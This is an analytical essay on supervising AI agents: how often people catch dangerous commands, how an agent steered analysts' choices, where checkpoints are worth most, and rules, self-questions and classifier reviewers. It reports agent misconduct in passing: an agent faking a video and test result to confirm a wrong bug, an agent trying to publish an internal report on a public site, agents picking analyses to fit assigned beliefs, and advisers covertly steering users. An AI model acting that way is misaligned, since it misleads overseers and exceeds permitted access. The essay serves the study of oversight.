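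Other features of the experiment probably helped the testers do better than people would in practice. They knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people careful. The command was "clearly dangerous", and the prompt contained all the evidence needed to reject it, which was not true of the sawmill's payment. The experiment tested only one kind of error, a bad command visible in plain text, so it doesn't directly show how often people catch false summaries, omitted facts or weak plans.

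The comparison with the classifier also has weaknesses. Anthropic designed the classifier to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, and the dangerous commands were actions of this kind. Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for the testers or the classifier in this experiment. A check that stopped everything would have caught all 1,053 commands but been useless. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace the prompts.

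In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026), a software developer outside the company who writes about AI security, accepts the main finding. Willison agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour, but points out that the classifier still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. The gap between 13.6% for people and 89% for the classifier is large enough that correcting for these weaknesses probably wouldn't reverse it for this kind of error. The exact human figure is much less certain and shouldn't be applied to invoices.

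### What users do with the prompts

Evidence from real projects is less precise because nobody planted a known error, but the people involved had something to lose. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That could be reasonable if nearly all the commands are safe, so the approval rate alone can't show whether users read the prompts.

Users reject 39% of the plans an agent presents, compared with 3% of its individual requests. They may read plans more carefully, since plans come up less often and describe the job in words they can follow. But a rejected plan isn't necessarily a caught mistake. A user might want the work done differently, or change her mind about what she wants when she sees it written out, whereas a request to list the files in a folder rarely gives anyone a reason to object.

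Many users have arranged to see fewer permission prompts, or none. Claude Code lets them write rules that allow it to run certain commands without asking. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one such rule for shell commands, which operate the computer directly. Anthropic counts 5% who allow any shell command and another 43% who allow any program in a language such as Python. The second kind of rule is hardly narrower than the first, since a Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger as easily as a shell command can. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five points every five weeks.

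A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off, so users in those sessions have no chance to catch a dangerous command at the prompt. As a rough illustration, if dangerous commands were spread evenly over sessions and users otherwise did as well as the testers, this alone would lower the overall catch rate from 13.6% to about 10%. Some people probably switch prompts off because they have taken the sensible precaution of running the agent on a machine that holds nothing of value, and others because they are in a hurry.

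Requests for approval can therefore fail because the user stops reading them or because she gets rid of them. Gusto, one of the companies Anthropic describes, adopted the classifier because frequent prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. A company that adds more prompts after a dangerous mistake could end up reviewing fewer commands than before.

### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

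Someone who reads the prompt closely can in principle reject a dangerous command because it is wrong, but much of what experts decide contains no clear error to catch. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that, in such work, the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert decides what to measure and how to read ambiguous evidence. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reported a randomised trial of that assumption.

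Fifty professional analysts with experience in estimating cause and effect from data spent about an hour using Claude Code on a job for a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative subsidised an advisory service that some of its members had joined, and its board wanted to know whether to extend the service to everyone or end it. The board would extend the service if it raised farms' productivity by about 3% to 4%, but hadn't said what it meant by productivity.

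Each analyst had to make four choices on the way to a recommendation. A coin flip decided, separately for each analyst and each choice, which of two options the agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to make the best honest case for that option. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, adds that the agent was not to falsify data and was to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts didn't know about any of this. The figures for the separate choices come from 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”* (2026), a Chinese report:

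| Choice | The two options | Analysts who followed the agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Measure of productivity** | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| **Weighting** | Every farm counts equally, or bigger producers count more | 90% |
| **Method** | Compare changes over time in farms that joined and farms that didn't, or compare the two groups directly and adjust for their differences | 82% |
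| **Farms covered** | Only farms that joined, or the whole membership | 81% |

Across all four choices, the analysts picked the agent's option 86% of the time. Someone who ignored the agent would have matched its coin flip half the time, so the excess over 50% reflects the agent's influence. On average, analysts were 72 percentage points more likely to pick an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. If nobody chose an option just to defy the agent, the coin flip determined about 72% of the choices, and in the other 28% the analyst would have made the same choice either way.

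Most analysts had probably not formed a view when the agent gave its own. KIberblick reports that the agent stated its preference first on 77% of the choices, and that on 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. That looks like the reduced search that Skitka found in the simulator. Reduced search doesn't explain the 38 cases in which the analyst had already expressed a preference. In those cases, analysts switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them and 6% of the time when it agreed, though the sample is too small for these rates to be precise. One analyst had spent more than 40 minutes reading the material and writing a plan, then accepted the agent's recommendation after it argued against two of the plan's choices.

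### The recommendation itself

The agent also had a randomly assigned preference on the final question, which had a smaller effect. 新智元 reports that 54% of the analysts recommended extending the service when the agent favoured extending it, and 36% when it favoured ending it. Herdağdelen and colleagues put the effect at 17 points (p = 0.069), meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about 7% of the time if the agent's preference made no difference. They also tested whether the agent could push analysts into a recommendation that conflicted with their own estimate. That effect was 23 points, and was also statistically uncertain (p = 0.11).

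The analysts made the final recommendation, but the estimated benefit largely determined it. Each of the four earlier choices could move that estimate by several percentage points, and the board's threshold was only 3% to 4%. In an analysis that Herdağdelen and colleagues label exploratory, knowing only how the coins had fallen on those four choices was enough to predict 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The analysis needs to be repeated with new participants. If the result holds up, a manager who reserves only the final decision for herself may have very little left to decide.

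### Why a fact-check would not have helped

Both options were defensible for every choice, so none of this shows that the analysts made mistakes. For example, a cooperative has good reason to look at yield per hectare if it is short of land, or at yield per unit of cost if it is short of cash. The trial therefore measured deference, which is letting someone else's preference settle a question. It has no catch rate because there were no errors to catch. The usual definitions of over-reliance and appropriate reliance don't apply either, since they require a correct answer.

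A reviewer could recalculate every figure in such an analysis and find no errors. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, worries about this kind of report, in which the code and calculations are correct but the conclusion depends on judgements that the analyst barely considered. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) shows how much those judgements can change an agent's conclusions. In its experiments, agents given the same data but opposing prior beliefs reported different and often opposing conclusions on questions from political science, public health, psychology and biology. After exploring the data, they tended to select a final analysis that matched the belief they had been given. It would help a reviewer to see how the answer changes when someone makes a different choice. In the cooperative's case, she would then learn that the recommendation depended on what the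 board meant by productivity, and she could ask the board.

When one analyst writing one report has two equally good options, letting the agent pick saves time and loses no accuracy, so under the rule for when a check is worth making, the analyst has no reason to check. The case for deferring is weaker when many people use the same agent. KIberblick reports that without any assigned preference, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs. A board that hires three analysts for independent opinions may get the agent's usual choices three times and mistake this for agreement among experts. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report on the trial, says the researchers warn of this sort of false consensus.

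The board also couldn't find out by asking the analysts. In a questionnaire after the task, 77% of them repeated at least one of the agent's arguments when they explained their choices, some almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Analysts who had followed the agent on all four choices were about as confident as the rest (71 versus 73 out of 100).

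The analysts may have answered honestly. On the questionnaire, they had to explain why they had chosen one option over the other, so an analyst who found an argument convincing could give it without saying where she had heard it. They also remembered most of their decisions correctly, unlike the pilots who "remembered" instrument readings that had never appeared. But their accounts left out where their reasons came from, so a signature or a written justification is weak evidence that the signer reached the judgement independently.

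### How far the trial can be stretched

The agent in the trial argued for one side because the researchers told it to. KIberblick quotes them as saying that its influence came from "making the case for only one option", and it seldom explained why a competent analyst might prefer the alternative. An ordinary agent might argue less insistently, though its usual choices seem nearly as fixed. The trial used only one task, with artificial data. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and almost a third had two years of experience or less. The researchers publicly registered their analysis plan, which guards against picking favourable results later, but only after 17 participants had started.

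According to IT之家, neither experience, education, self-rated skill nor trust in AI reliably reduced the agent's influence. With only 50 participants, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit of experience. But experience probably didn't help much here, because expertise protects people mainly by letting them see that something is wrong.

There is also some evidence that the agent helped the analysts. Eleven others had chosen to work without AI. 新智元 reports that graders who didn't know who had used the agent found serious errors in 6 of those 11 analyses, but in only 3 of the 50 done with it. The analysts with the agent also finished faster, in a median of 65 minutes against 90. The comparison is weak because the group without AI was small and people chose their own group, so the true difference could be much smaller. Still, an agent can reduce errors in a piece of work while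 taking over the judgements in it, and a company that counted only errors wouldn't notice the second effect.

People also follow AI when it promotes a worse option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues with 233 participants. They rated options in everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend, before and after consulting an AI adviser. The researchers designed each decision to have one best option and three worse ones. Advisers with a hidden aim of promoting a worse option shifted preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and up to 20 in emotional ones. In the financial decisions, 86.8% of participants called one of these advisers helpful and 78.9% called the other helpful. These advisers talked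 with participants and did not carry out tasks as agents do, but the participants, unlike the analysts, had a better option to choose.

### People who did check

Some people supervise agents well, at least by the testers' standards. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) reports a study of 20 professionals with varying experience in data science. All used the same agent on the same task, a hiring test from a major US company, and thought aloud as they worked. Those who delegated more to the agent completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's output, so they finished less of the test.

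Twenty people are too few to give a reliable catch rate, and they decided for themselves how much to delegate. Still, the result is more consistent with the cooperative trial than it might seem. An expert who looks closely can recognise an invalid answer on a hiring test, but when the agent chooses between two valid options, her knowledge gives her no reason to question the choice. The experts' checking also left them with unfinished work, so an employer who scored candidates only on how much they completed would have preferred those who checked less.

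Anthropic's economic research on Claude Code similarly found that people who know their subject succeed more often with the agent and recover more easily from errors and misunderstandings. Subject knowledge matters more for this than coding skill. This suggests the furniture maker would do better with a clerk who knows the suppliers than with a programmer who knows the agent. But the finding doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from better checking, because someone who knows the subject can also give clearer instructions, which leave the agent fewer chances to go wrong.

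Working with agents doesn't necessarily make people careless over time, either. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 software developers across 103 projects before and after they adopted agents. Afterwards they tested their code somewhat more, and the descriptions they attached to proposed changes became 76.8% longer. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, as earlier research on complacency would predict, but reviews changed in the same way among 228 developers on projects with no agent activity. Awan therefore attributes the decline to wider changes in how people develop software.

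The comparison group makes this stronger evidence than a before-and-after count. It isn't conclusive, because developers on the comparison projects may have used AI tools that left no trace in the project records, and agents may have drafted some of the longer descriptions. Awan also measured developers' habits rather than how many errors they caught, and a developer who writes more tests can still approve a bad change.

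*Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* gives an example of successful checking. Luu asked an agent to find which change to a program had introduced a bug. Its first answer couldn't be right because it fell outside the range of dates Luu had given. After one or two more obviously wrong answers, the agent named a plausible change and reported that a test had confirmed it. Luu asked for a video, and the agent produced a convincing one that showed the feature working before the change and failing after it.

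Something still felt wrong, so Luu ran the program by hand, before and after the change, and discovered that the agent had staged the video in an artificial browser environment. Only Luu's own run was an independent check, because the agent had produced both the test report and the video that seemed to support its claim. Catching this took a reviewer who was already suspicious after several wrong answers and could run the program without the agent's help. The next change the agent named was the right one, and Luu still thought the exercise had saved a huge amount of time.

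## Where in a task a check is worth most

Luu exposed the staged video by running the program by hand, but no reviewer has time to do that for everything an agent produces, or often even to read it all. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, repeats their estimates of how long one employee would need to read a week of agent output at 250 words a minute. It would take 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week.

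Reviewers therefore have to leave most of an agent's work unread, and the useful question is which parts to check. A rough calculation helps.

### The value of one check

The rule for when to check an invoice compared the loss a check would prevent with the time it takes. It left out the cost of repairing an error once someone has caught it and the cost of stopping work that was fine. Without a check, the expected loss is *p* · *L*, the chance of an error times the damage it does. With a check, the company pays *R* to repair each error the reviewer catches and still loses *L* on each one she misses. It also pays for her time and for any needless stops. Subtracting the second total from the first gives the value of the check:

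*V* = *p* · *h* · (*L* − *R*) − *c* − (1 − *p*) · *f* · *D*

Here *h* is the catch rate, *c* is the cost of the reviewer's time, *f* is the false alarm rate and *D* is the cost of a needless stop.

A very accurate check can be worthless if *L* − *R* is close to zero. The furniture maker's bank statement is almost certain to show that €18,400 went to the wrong account, so *h* is close to 1. But by then the money has gone, and *R* is nearly as large as *L*. A phone call to the sawmill before the payment may be less certain to expose the fraud, but it is worth far more.

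The catch rate also depends on how much else the reviewer has to check. The catch rate of Anthropic's testers fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If fatigue explains the drop, each extra check makes the reviewer worse at all the others. Checks on harmless steps would then use up attention that reviewers need for the risky ones.

### Three ways to spend a reviewer's time

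Suppose an agent settles a company's monthly invoices in 100 steps. The run has a 2% chance of containing one error that costs $50,000, so the expected loss without review is $1,000. A reviewer costs $60 an hour. Assume for now that a caught error costs nothing to fix, there are no false alarms, and any error is in one of four risky steps, such as changing bank details or releasing a large payment.

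| Arrangement | Catch rate | Loss prevented | Reviewer's time | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **100 ten-second prompts** | 5% | $50 | $16.67 | about $33 |
| **Four ten-second prompts at the risky steps** | 17% | $170 | $0.67 | about $169 |
| **Four five-minute checks against original records** | 80% | $800 | $20.00 | $780 |

These figures are invented, except for the catch rates of 5% and 17%, which come from reviews of coding commands. They stand in for a tired reviewer and a fresh one, but a clerk checking invoices could do better or worse. The 80% is an assumption about someone who checks the payment against the supplier file and the delivery record.

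Cutting the prompts from 100 to four raises the net value by $136. Only $16 of that is saved time, and the other $120 comes from the reviewer being more alert at the steps that matter. If she stayed that alert through all 100 prompts, they would be worth about $153, nearly as much as the four.

Each long check takes five minutes, thirty times as long as each of the four quick prompts, but the long checks are still by far the best use of her time. They let her verify what the agent reports, whereas in ten seconds she can only approve or reject it.

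### What would overturn the ranking

The 80% figure could be badly wrong without changing the order, because the long checks beat the quick prompts as long as they catch more than about 19% of errors. They could fall below that if the original records contain the same mistake. If a fraudster persuaded someone to change the supplier file last month, comparing the payment with the file will show no discrepancy.

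Picking the right four steps matters more. If only 20% of errors occur at those steps, the four quick prompts are no more useful than the hundred. The long checks remain more useful than the hundred prompts until that share drops below about 7%. A company that has never looked into where its agent goes wrong shouldn't be confident that its share is above either figure, and it would be sensible to check a few of the other steps at random.

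If the possible error would cost less than about $1,500, the four quick prompts become worth more than the four long checks. Below about $200, even the quick prompts cost more than they save.

False alarms reduce the value of the hundred-prompt arrangement most. If the reviewer wrongly stops one in a hundred sound steps, each run has about one needless stop. The arrangement then loses all its value if each needless stop costs more than $33.

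The formula also leaves out waiting time. An agent that needs an answer may sit idle while the reviewer is in a meeting, whether or not anything is wrong. According to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), 80% of the delays in Claude sessions at Anthropic come from agents waiting for human input. Monthly invoices can usually wait until the afternoon, but when an agent is restoring a crashed website, the delay from four long checks might do more harm than the checks prevent.

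A reviewer's fatigue also carries over from one task to the next. A reviewer who handles fifteen such runs a day, with four prompts in each, sees 60 prompts. If her catch rate falls to 5% by the last few runs, the quick prompts in those runs are worth about $49 per run instead of $169. Limiting the prompts in each task saves little attention if one person reviews every task.

A second check is usually worth less than the first. After a check that catches 80% of errors, $200 of the original $1,000 expected loss remains. A second check, equally good and independent of the first, would save $160 of that, or $140 after paying $20 for the reviewer's time. If it uses the same records as the first, it may catch no more errors and still cost $20. Where to check therefore depends partly on what the reviewer can see at each point that she couldn't see elsewhere.

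### The plan

A mistake in a plan takes almost no work to fix, because the agent has not done anything yet. If the clerk notices that the plan leaves out the delivery records, she can add a line. Omissions are also easier to see in a plan than later, when she has fourteen results to review and nothing to remind her of what is missing. But the plan contains no account number or delivery figures, so she can't check the facts the agent will find. The agent also may not follow the plan, even if it is sound.

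The fact that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, against 3% of single permission requests, doesn't prove that people catch more errors in plans, because a rejection rate mixes catches with false alarms:

rejection rate = *p* · *h* + (1 − *p*) · *f*

Suppose, for illustration, that one plan in ten is flawed. Users who reject 39% of plans could be catching 90% of the flawed ones and turning down a third of the sound ones, or they could be rejecting 39% of each kind because they can't tell them apart.

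*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested plan review on tasks with known answers. In the study, 248 people supervised an agent through six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying off a credit card and booking a flight. One group could edit the agent's plan before it ran, another could approve or correct each action, a third could do both and a fourth could do neither. Three of the six plans were flawed. Among the people who couldn't edit the plans, only 3% to 21% distrusted a flawed one, depending on the task and the group. Across all six tasks, people's trust matched the plan's quality about half the time, whether or not they could edit it.

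Some of this trust was reasonable. The credit card plan was flawed, but the agent running alone still completed the task correctly 78% of the time. A currency exchange task is a better test, because its plan combined two transactions into one step and the agent never completed the task using it. Yet only 11% of one group and 20% of another distrusted that plan.

Editing raised the success rate on the currency task from zero to about 12%, but it did harm elsewhere because people also changed plans that were already right. On a task about setting alarms, the agent running alone succeeded 95% of the time with its original plan and 75% of the time with a plan that participants could edit. Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, yet average plan quality fell slightly, from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7 on a five-point scale. Frequent intervention is therefore poor evidence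 of good review, and the same caution applies to the 39%.

The sixth task, a trip to Japan, had a faultless plan, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Checking the plan couldn't have caught this error. The agent succeeded about 5% of the time when it carried out the plan alone and about 22% when participants could correct each action. More generally, about a third of the runs that started from a high-quality plan ended with a wrong result. He and colleagues conclude that taking part in execution helps more consistently than taking part in planning, although the benefit of taking part in execution was statistically significant only for the Japan trip.

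The study's agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already old when the study was published. Current agents plan and act much better, so the success rates are out of date. There is less reason to think that people's tendency to trust a plan because it is neatly numbered has changed. The participants were also paid online workers, who earned a bonus of five pence for each good plan or correct result.

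### Facts that many later steps depend on

If each of 50 steps has an independent 1% chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5%. A reviewer who waits until the end has to find the error, and the agent may have to redo everything that followed from it. If every step depends on the one before, the agent would have to redo about 25 steps on average. A perfect check after every tenth step would reduce that to about five.

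Real tasks, however, rarely form a single chain. An error in one invoice usually does not affect the other thirteen, so a check after every tenth step would often interrupt the work at a point where no later step depends on the result. Checks are more useful after steps whose results the agent will use repeatedly, such as a supplier's account number, an exchange rate or the cutoff date for the month's invoices.

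By the earlier estimate, phoning the sawmill to check its account number is worth about €166 for a single payment. If the company would make six payments of that size before anyone noticed a wrong number, the same call is worth nearly €1,000, and it still takes only a few minutes. If the reviewer calls before any money moves, fixing the error only requires correcting one field in a file.

The check covers only the fact that the reviewer thought to check. A manager who confirms the account number learns nothing about the rejected panels. Facts can also change after she confirms them, as the delivery record does in *AGIBenchmark*'s invoice task. Some of the most influential "facts" are choices. In the cooperative trial, the estimate depended heavily on what the agent meant by productivity. Someone could have settled that early by asking the board one question, but most of the analysts didn't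 realise how much the estimate depended on it.

### Hand-offs between agents

Companies often divide a task among several agents, each of which passes its results to the next. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe et al., 2026), a framework for validating agents in drug development, describes how this can go wrong when agents choose hospitals for a clinical trial. One agent reads the trial's requirements, and another retrieves each hospital's record of enrolling patients. But the hand-off leaves out the hospitals' current capacity or the age of the data, so the final ranking is misleading even though each agent did its part correctly.

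A reviewer who reads only the second agent's message would probably find nothing wrong with it. To catch the omission, she needs to know what the next agent requires or compare the message with its source records. Mitchell and colleagues point to a related failure in which the receiving agent needs information and doesn't ask for it. In both cases, the missing information may never appear again in anything a person sees, so the hand-off is the best place to look for it.

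Software can do much of this checking. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), suggests that agents communicate in fixed formats instead of free text, mainly to stop unintended instructions from passing between them. A fixed format would also help with omissions. If the form has a compulsory field for current capacity, with a date, software can reject a hand-off that leaves it empty without involving the reviewer. But the software can't tell whether the figure is right.

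Fixing the omission at this point usually means resending the message with the missing item. It gets much more expensive once the company has signed contracts with the wrong hospitals. It is unclear how often people catch such omissions, because the hospital example comes from interviews with 18 experts, not from an experiment with known errors.

Correct parts can also add up to a bad result even when nothing is missing. In another of Burugupalli and colleagues' examples, an agent correctly identifies that a trial is enrolling patients too slowly, but attributes this to the hospitals when the cause is the rules about who may take part. A field-by-field check of the hand-off would miss this error. To catch it, someone would have to ask whether the explanation fits the evidence.

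### The last moment before an irreversible action

Just before a payment, the potential loss is largest but still easy to prevent, since the manager only has to cancel. She can also see who will receive the money, how much, and in which account, whereas in the plan she could see only what was intended. If the company can check only once, this is the natural place to do it.

The reviewer can't see how the agent arrived at those details. The prompt for the sawmill's payment looked right because the errors had all happened several steps earlier. A stop in the right place gives her time to open the supplier file, but it helps very little if she doesn't open it.

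Data from real Claude Code sessions suggest that people often don't use the chance to stop a harmful action before it happens. Anthropic took sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review and had a model grade the harm in each from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file on the user's own machine scored 0, because the user could easily undo it. Deleting rows from a company's live database scored 7, and irreversible harm to a whole company scored 10. Among flagged sessions in which people approved the actions, 6.3% contained an action at level 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in which a classifier reviewed the actions. Some very harmful actions therefore got past manual approval, but the comparison doesn't show that manual approval caused the difference, because users chose their own mode and those who kept manual approval may have had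 riskier projects. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which is reasonable if they examine each change before approving it.

It is often impossible to tell from an action alone whether it can be undone. For example, one common programming command discards all changes since the last saved version. This could destroy a week's work but is harmless if nothing has changed, so Anthropic now gives its classifier the state of the project before such a command runs. Similarly, copying code to a private store is routine, but copying it to a public one may leak a company's secrets.

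Actions that send something outside the company are hard to reverse even when they look mild. In one case inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. A classifier blocked the attempt. If the report had gone up, someone could have deleted the page within minutes, but not the copies other people might have made. Similarly, sending a customer a correction doesn't remove the original email.

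A list of irreversible actions should include those the agent could take but normally doesn't. Burugupalli and colleagues rate an agent's risk by the actions it could take with its tools and passwords if a safeguard failed. They don't count a human reviewer as a reason to rate an agent low-risk at the start, and instead treat the reviewer as a safeguard whose effectiveness the company has to test. By that standard, an invoice agent whose password also lets it edit payroll needs checks on payroll edits, even if nobody has ever asked it to make any.

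Companies can also make actions easier to undo. If the furniture maker's bank holds each new payment for a day, a check the next morning can still stop it at almost no cost. Holding drafts for an hour before sending them and keeping deleted files in a recovery folder for a month have the same effect. These delays lower *R* for every later check without requiring anyone to be more attentive.

### The final result

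At the end of a task, the reviewer can compare the outcome with her original goal, which may have changed while the agent worked. She can also check the actual results, such as payments from the bank account or items in the shopping cart, instead of the agent's plan or request.

How well a check at a critical point works depends on whether the user looks there. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* includes a small study in which 12 employees of a large technology firm used a web-browsing agent. They could edit its plan, take over the browser, approve irreversible actions and read a summary with the final answer, so they had nearly every kind of checkpoint, but 16 of the 31 completed attempts ended with a wrong result. The participants had several tasks running at once, as they probably would at work.

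In one of the wrong attempts, a participant ordering food believed the agent's log, which recorded three items added to the cart. The cart held only two, and looking at it would have taken seconds. The worst results came on a calculation of how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they visited four times in a year, where 10 of 12 attempts ended in a wrong answer. In later experiments with the same agent, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

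Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewing outputs alone can't reliably catch agents' errors. That is right for an agent that pays invoices, because its most expensive errors have already happened by the time it reports. The argument is less convincing for a draft that nobody has used yet. If the agent has only calculated the cost of the family's aquarium trip, the family can look up the ticket prices and redo the sum in a few minutes before buying anything. In cases like this, one good check at the end can be worth more than several checks along the way, because the reviewer sees everything at once and waiting does no harm.

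### Reviewing in batches

Stopping the agent at each risky step also interrupts the reviewer. Hochstein quotes an engineer from the Anthropic study who compared the agents' requests to those of children, where a child who wants a juice box opened sounds as urgent as one who is bleeding. A reviewer who answers each request as it arrives will spend much of her attention on minor ones.

The alternative is for the agent to prepare everything and for a person to check the risky items together. The furniture maker's agent could match all fourteen invoices and queue the payments without sending any. The manager would then check them in one sitting, with the supplier file and delivery records open, so the agent would wait for her once instead of fourteen times. She would save the time it takes to refocus after each interruption, and seeing the payments side by side, she could spot a duplicate that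 looks harmless on its own.

The manager can review a batch of the agent's actions afterward only if they can be undone. She can review edits to internal notes at the end of the week, because someone can change them back, but she has to review payments before they go out. Batching also suits independent items better than long chains of dependent steps, since an early error in a chain would spoil everything the agent builds on it before her next review.

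Batching approvals doesn't remove fatigue. Reviewing a list of 100 payments is much like answering 100 prompts, and the reviewer may be more tempted to approve the whole list with one click. It makes more sense to batch the four risky payments than all 100. Returning to old work can also be difficult. Participants in the study with the browsing agent wanted to leave it running while they did other things, but they found its long record frustrating when they came back, and one found it hard to go back to a point they had missed.

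He and colleagues suggest combining a batch with a review of the plan. The agent would first run the whole task in a simulation, and the person would review the plan and the simulated results before the agent did anything real. In the Japan task, she would have seen the wrong itinerary next to the faultless plan. They didn't test the idea, and it would work only as well as the simulation. Simulating the sawmill's payment would have shown no problem, because a simulated bank accepts the fraudster's account number as readily as the real one.

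### What Singapore recommends

Singapore has published some of the most specific official advice on where to put checkpoints. A government announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), presents the framework as guidance for organisations that deploy agents. IMDA wrote it and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. It accepts that people can't continuously oversee everything agents do at scale, and recommends human approval for four kinds of action:

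- High-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare or law.
- Irreversible actions, such as deleting data permanently, sending messages or making payments.
- Unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.
- Actions that users themselves want to approve, such as purchases above a certain amount.

The list fits the formula well. High stakes mean a large *L*, irreversible actions have a large *R* if someone catches the error too late, and unusual behaviour is a sign that *p* may be higher than normal. The list covers facts and hand-offs less well, because it is mainly about what the agent does rather than the information it relies on.

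For the furniture maker, the rule on irreversible actions would require approval of all fourteen payments. The manager approved the sawmill's payment, so that rule wouldn't have helped. The rule on unusual behaviour would have been more useful if the company had counted a new bank account as unusual, because it would have singled out one of the fourteen payments. Even then, she could have approved it with a click, because approval doesn't require her to phone anyone.

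IMDA suggests keeping approval requests short and making the risk clear. It also notes that letting someone edit a complicated plan may be more productive than asking for a yes or no, though the results of the plan-editing experiment are a reason for caution about this. For high-risk actions, companies can require a written justification. This will at least slow the reviewer down, but the analysts in the cooperative trial wrote justifications that repeated the agent's own arguments. IMDA also recommends tracking how often reviewers override the agent and how quickly they respond, as possible signs of careless approval. A low override rate could equally mean that the agent is good, for the same reason that the 39% is hard to interpret. If no reviewer is reachable, the agent's action should be denied by default.

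The framework's example of checkpoints in practice is CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent. It can read files without asking but needs approval to change them, and that approval lasts for one session. It also needs approval to run a shell command, but users can make the approval permanent for a project or a command. Teams can loosen the settings for a prototype and tighten them for a project with access to live systems or secret data.

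Most of this follows the risk of each action, but how long approvals last seems to be the wrong way round. A shell command can usually do more damage than a file edit, yet the user may have to approve it only once. Tencent partly makes up for this by having CodeBuddy ask again when a command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious. For example, after a developer approves a command that downloads documentation, CodeBuddy can ask again if a later version also writes an unexpected file to the computer.

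## Who decides that a check is needed: fixed rules, the agent or a second model

A phone call could have stopped the sawmill's payment, but the manager had no particular reason to check that payment rather than the other thirteen. A company can write rules that specify which steps to check, let the agent ask for a check when it is unsure, or have a second model review what the agent proposes. Coding agents now commonly combine all three methods.

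### Fixed rules

A fixed rule compares an action, and perhaps a detail such as an amount or a destination, with a list. If they match, the software allows the action, blocks it or asks a person. For example, a rule that stops every payment whose account number differs from the one in the supplier file takes almost no computing power and works as well on the five-hundredth payment as on the first.

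Claude Code lets users write rules of all three kinds. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode*, a rule that forbids an action applies even in the mode that skips permission prompts. An instruction given in conversation, such as to publish nothing until the user has reviewed it, is less reliable because the software can lose it when condensing a long conversation. Anthropic therefore recommends a rule for anything that must never happen.

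Fixed rules cover only the circumstances that their author included. A rule that stops payments above €10,000 would interrupt the manager every month for the rent but let through twenty fraudulent payments of €900. It also wouldn't stop the agent from editing the supplier file, where one wrong edit could misdirect every later payment to the sawmill.

People also write rules that are far too broad. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizeable minority of staff at OpenAI let the company's coding agent run any command beginning with "python". One settings file always allowed the agent to start another agent with its safeguards off. Claude Code suspends the broadest permissions of this kind while its automated reviewer is on, because actions they allow would otherwise skip its review.

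### Questions from the agent

An agent can use much more information than a fixed rule can, including the whole conversation and the files it has read. It can also ask the user before it does any damage, and the user may need only a few seconds to answer.

Claude's constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026 to describe how its models should behave, says that waiting for a person takes a lot of time on long tasks. It suggests that Claude find ways to keep working, for instance by making choices that are clear and easy to reverse. But it asks for special caution just before potentially destructive actions, because that is when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay. The formula for the value of a check also favours checking at that point.

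OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, has been based on faithfulness to human intent since October 2026. It treats instructions as usually the clearest signal of what people want, and relies on the model's judgement where instructions don't cover a situation. The model often has to use that judgement to decide whether to ask.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it. In 35% of these stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it sought approval for an action. These figures don't show whether it stopped at the right moments. Product settings also affect whether the agent asks. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, encourages it to continue without asking clarifying questions.

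The main weakness of letting the agent decide is that an agent that has not detected its own error has no reason to ask for a check. The furniture maker's agent found a new account number in a message with the sawmill's name on it, and nothing in its task made the number look doubtful.

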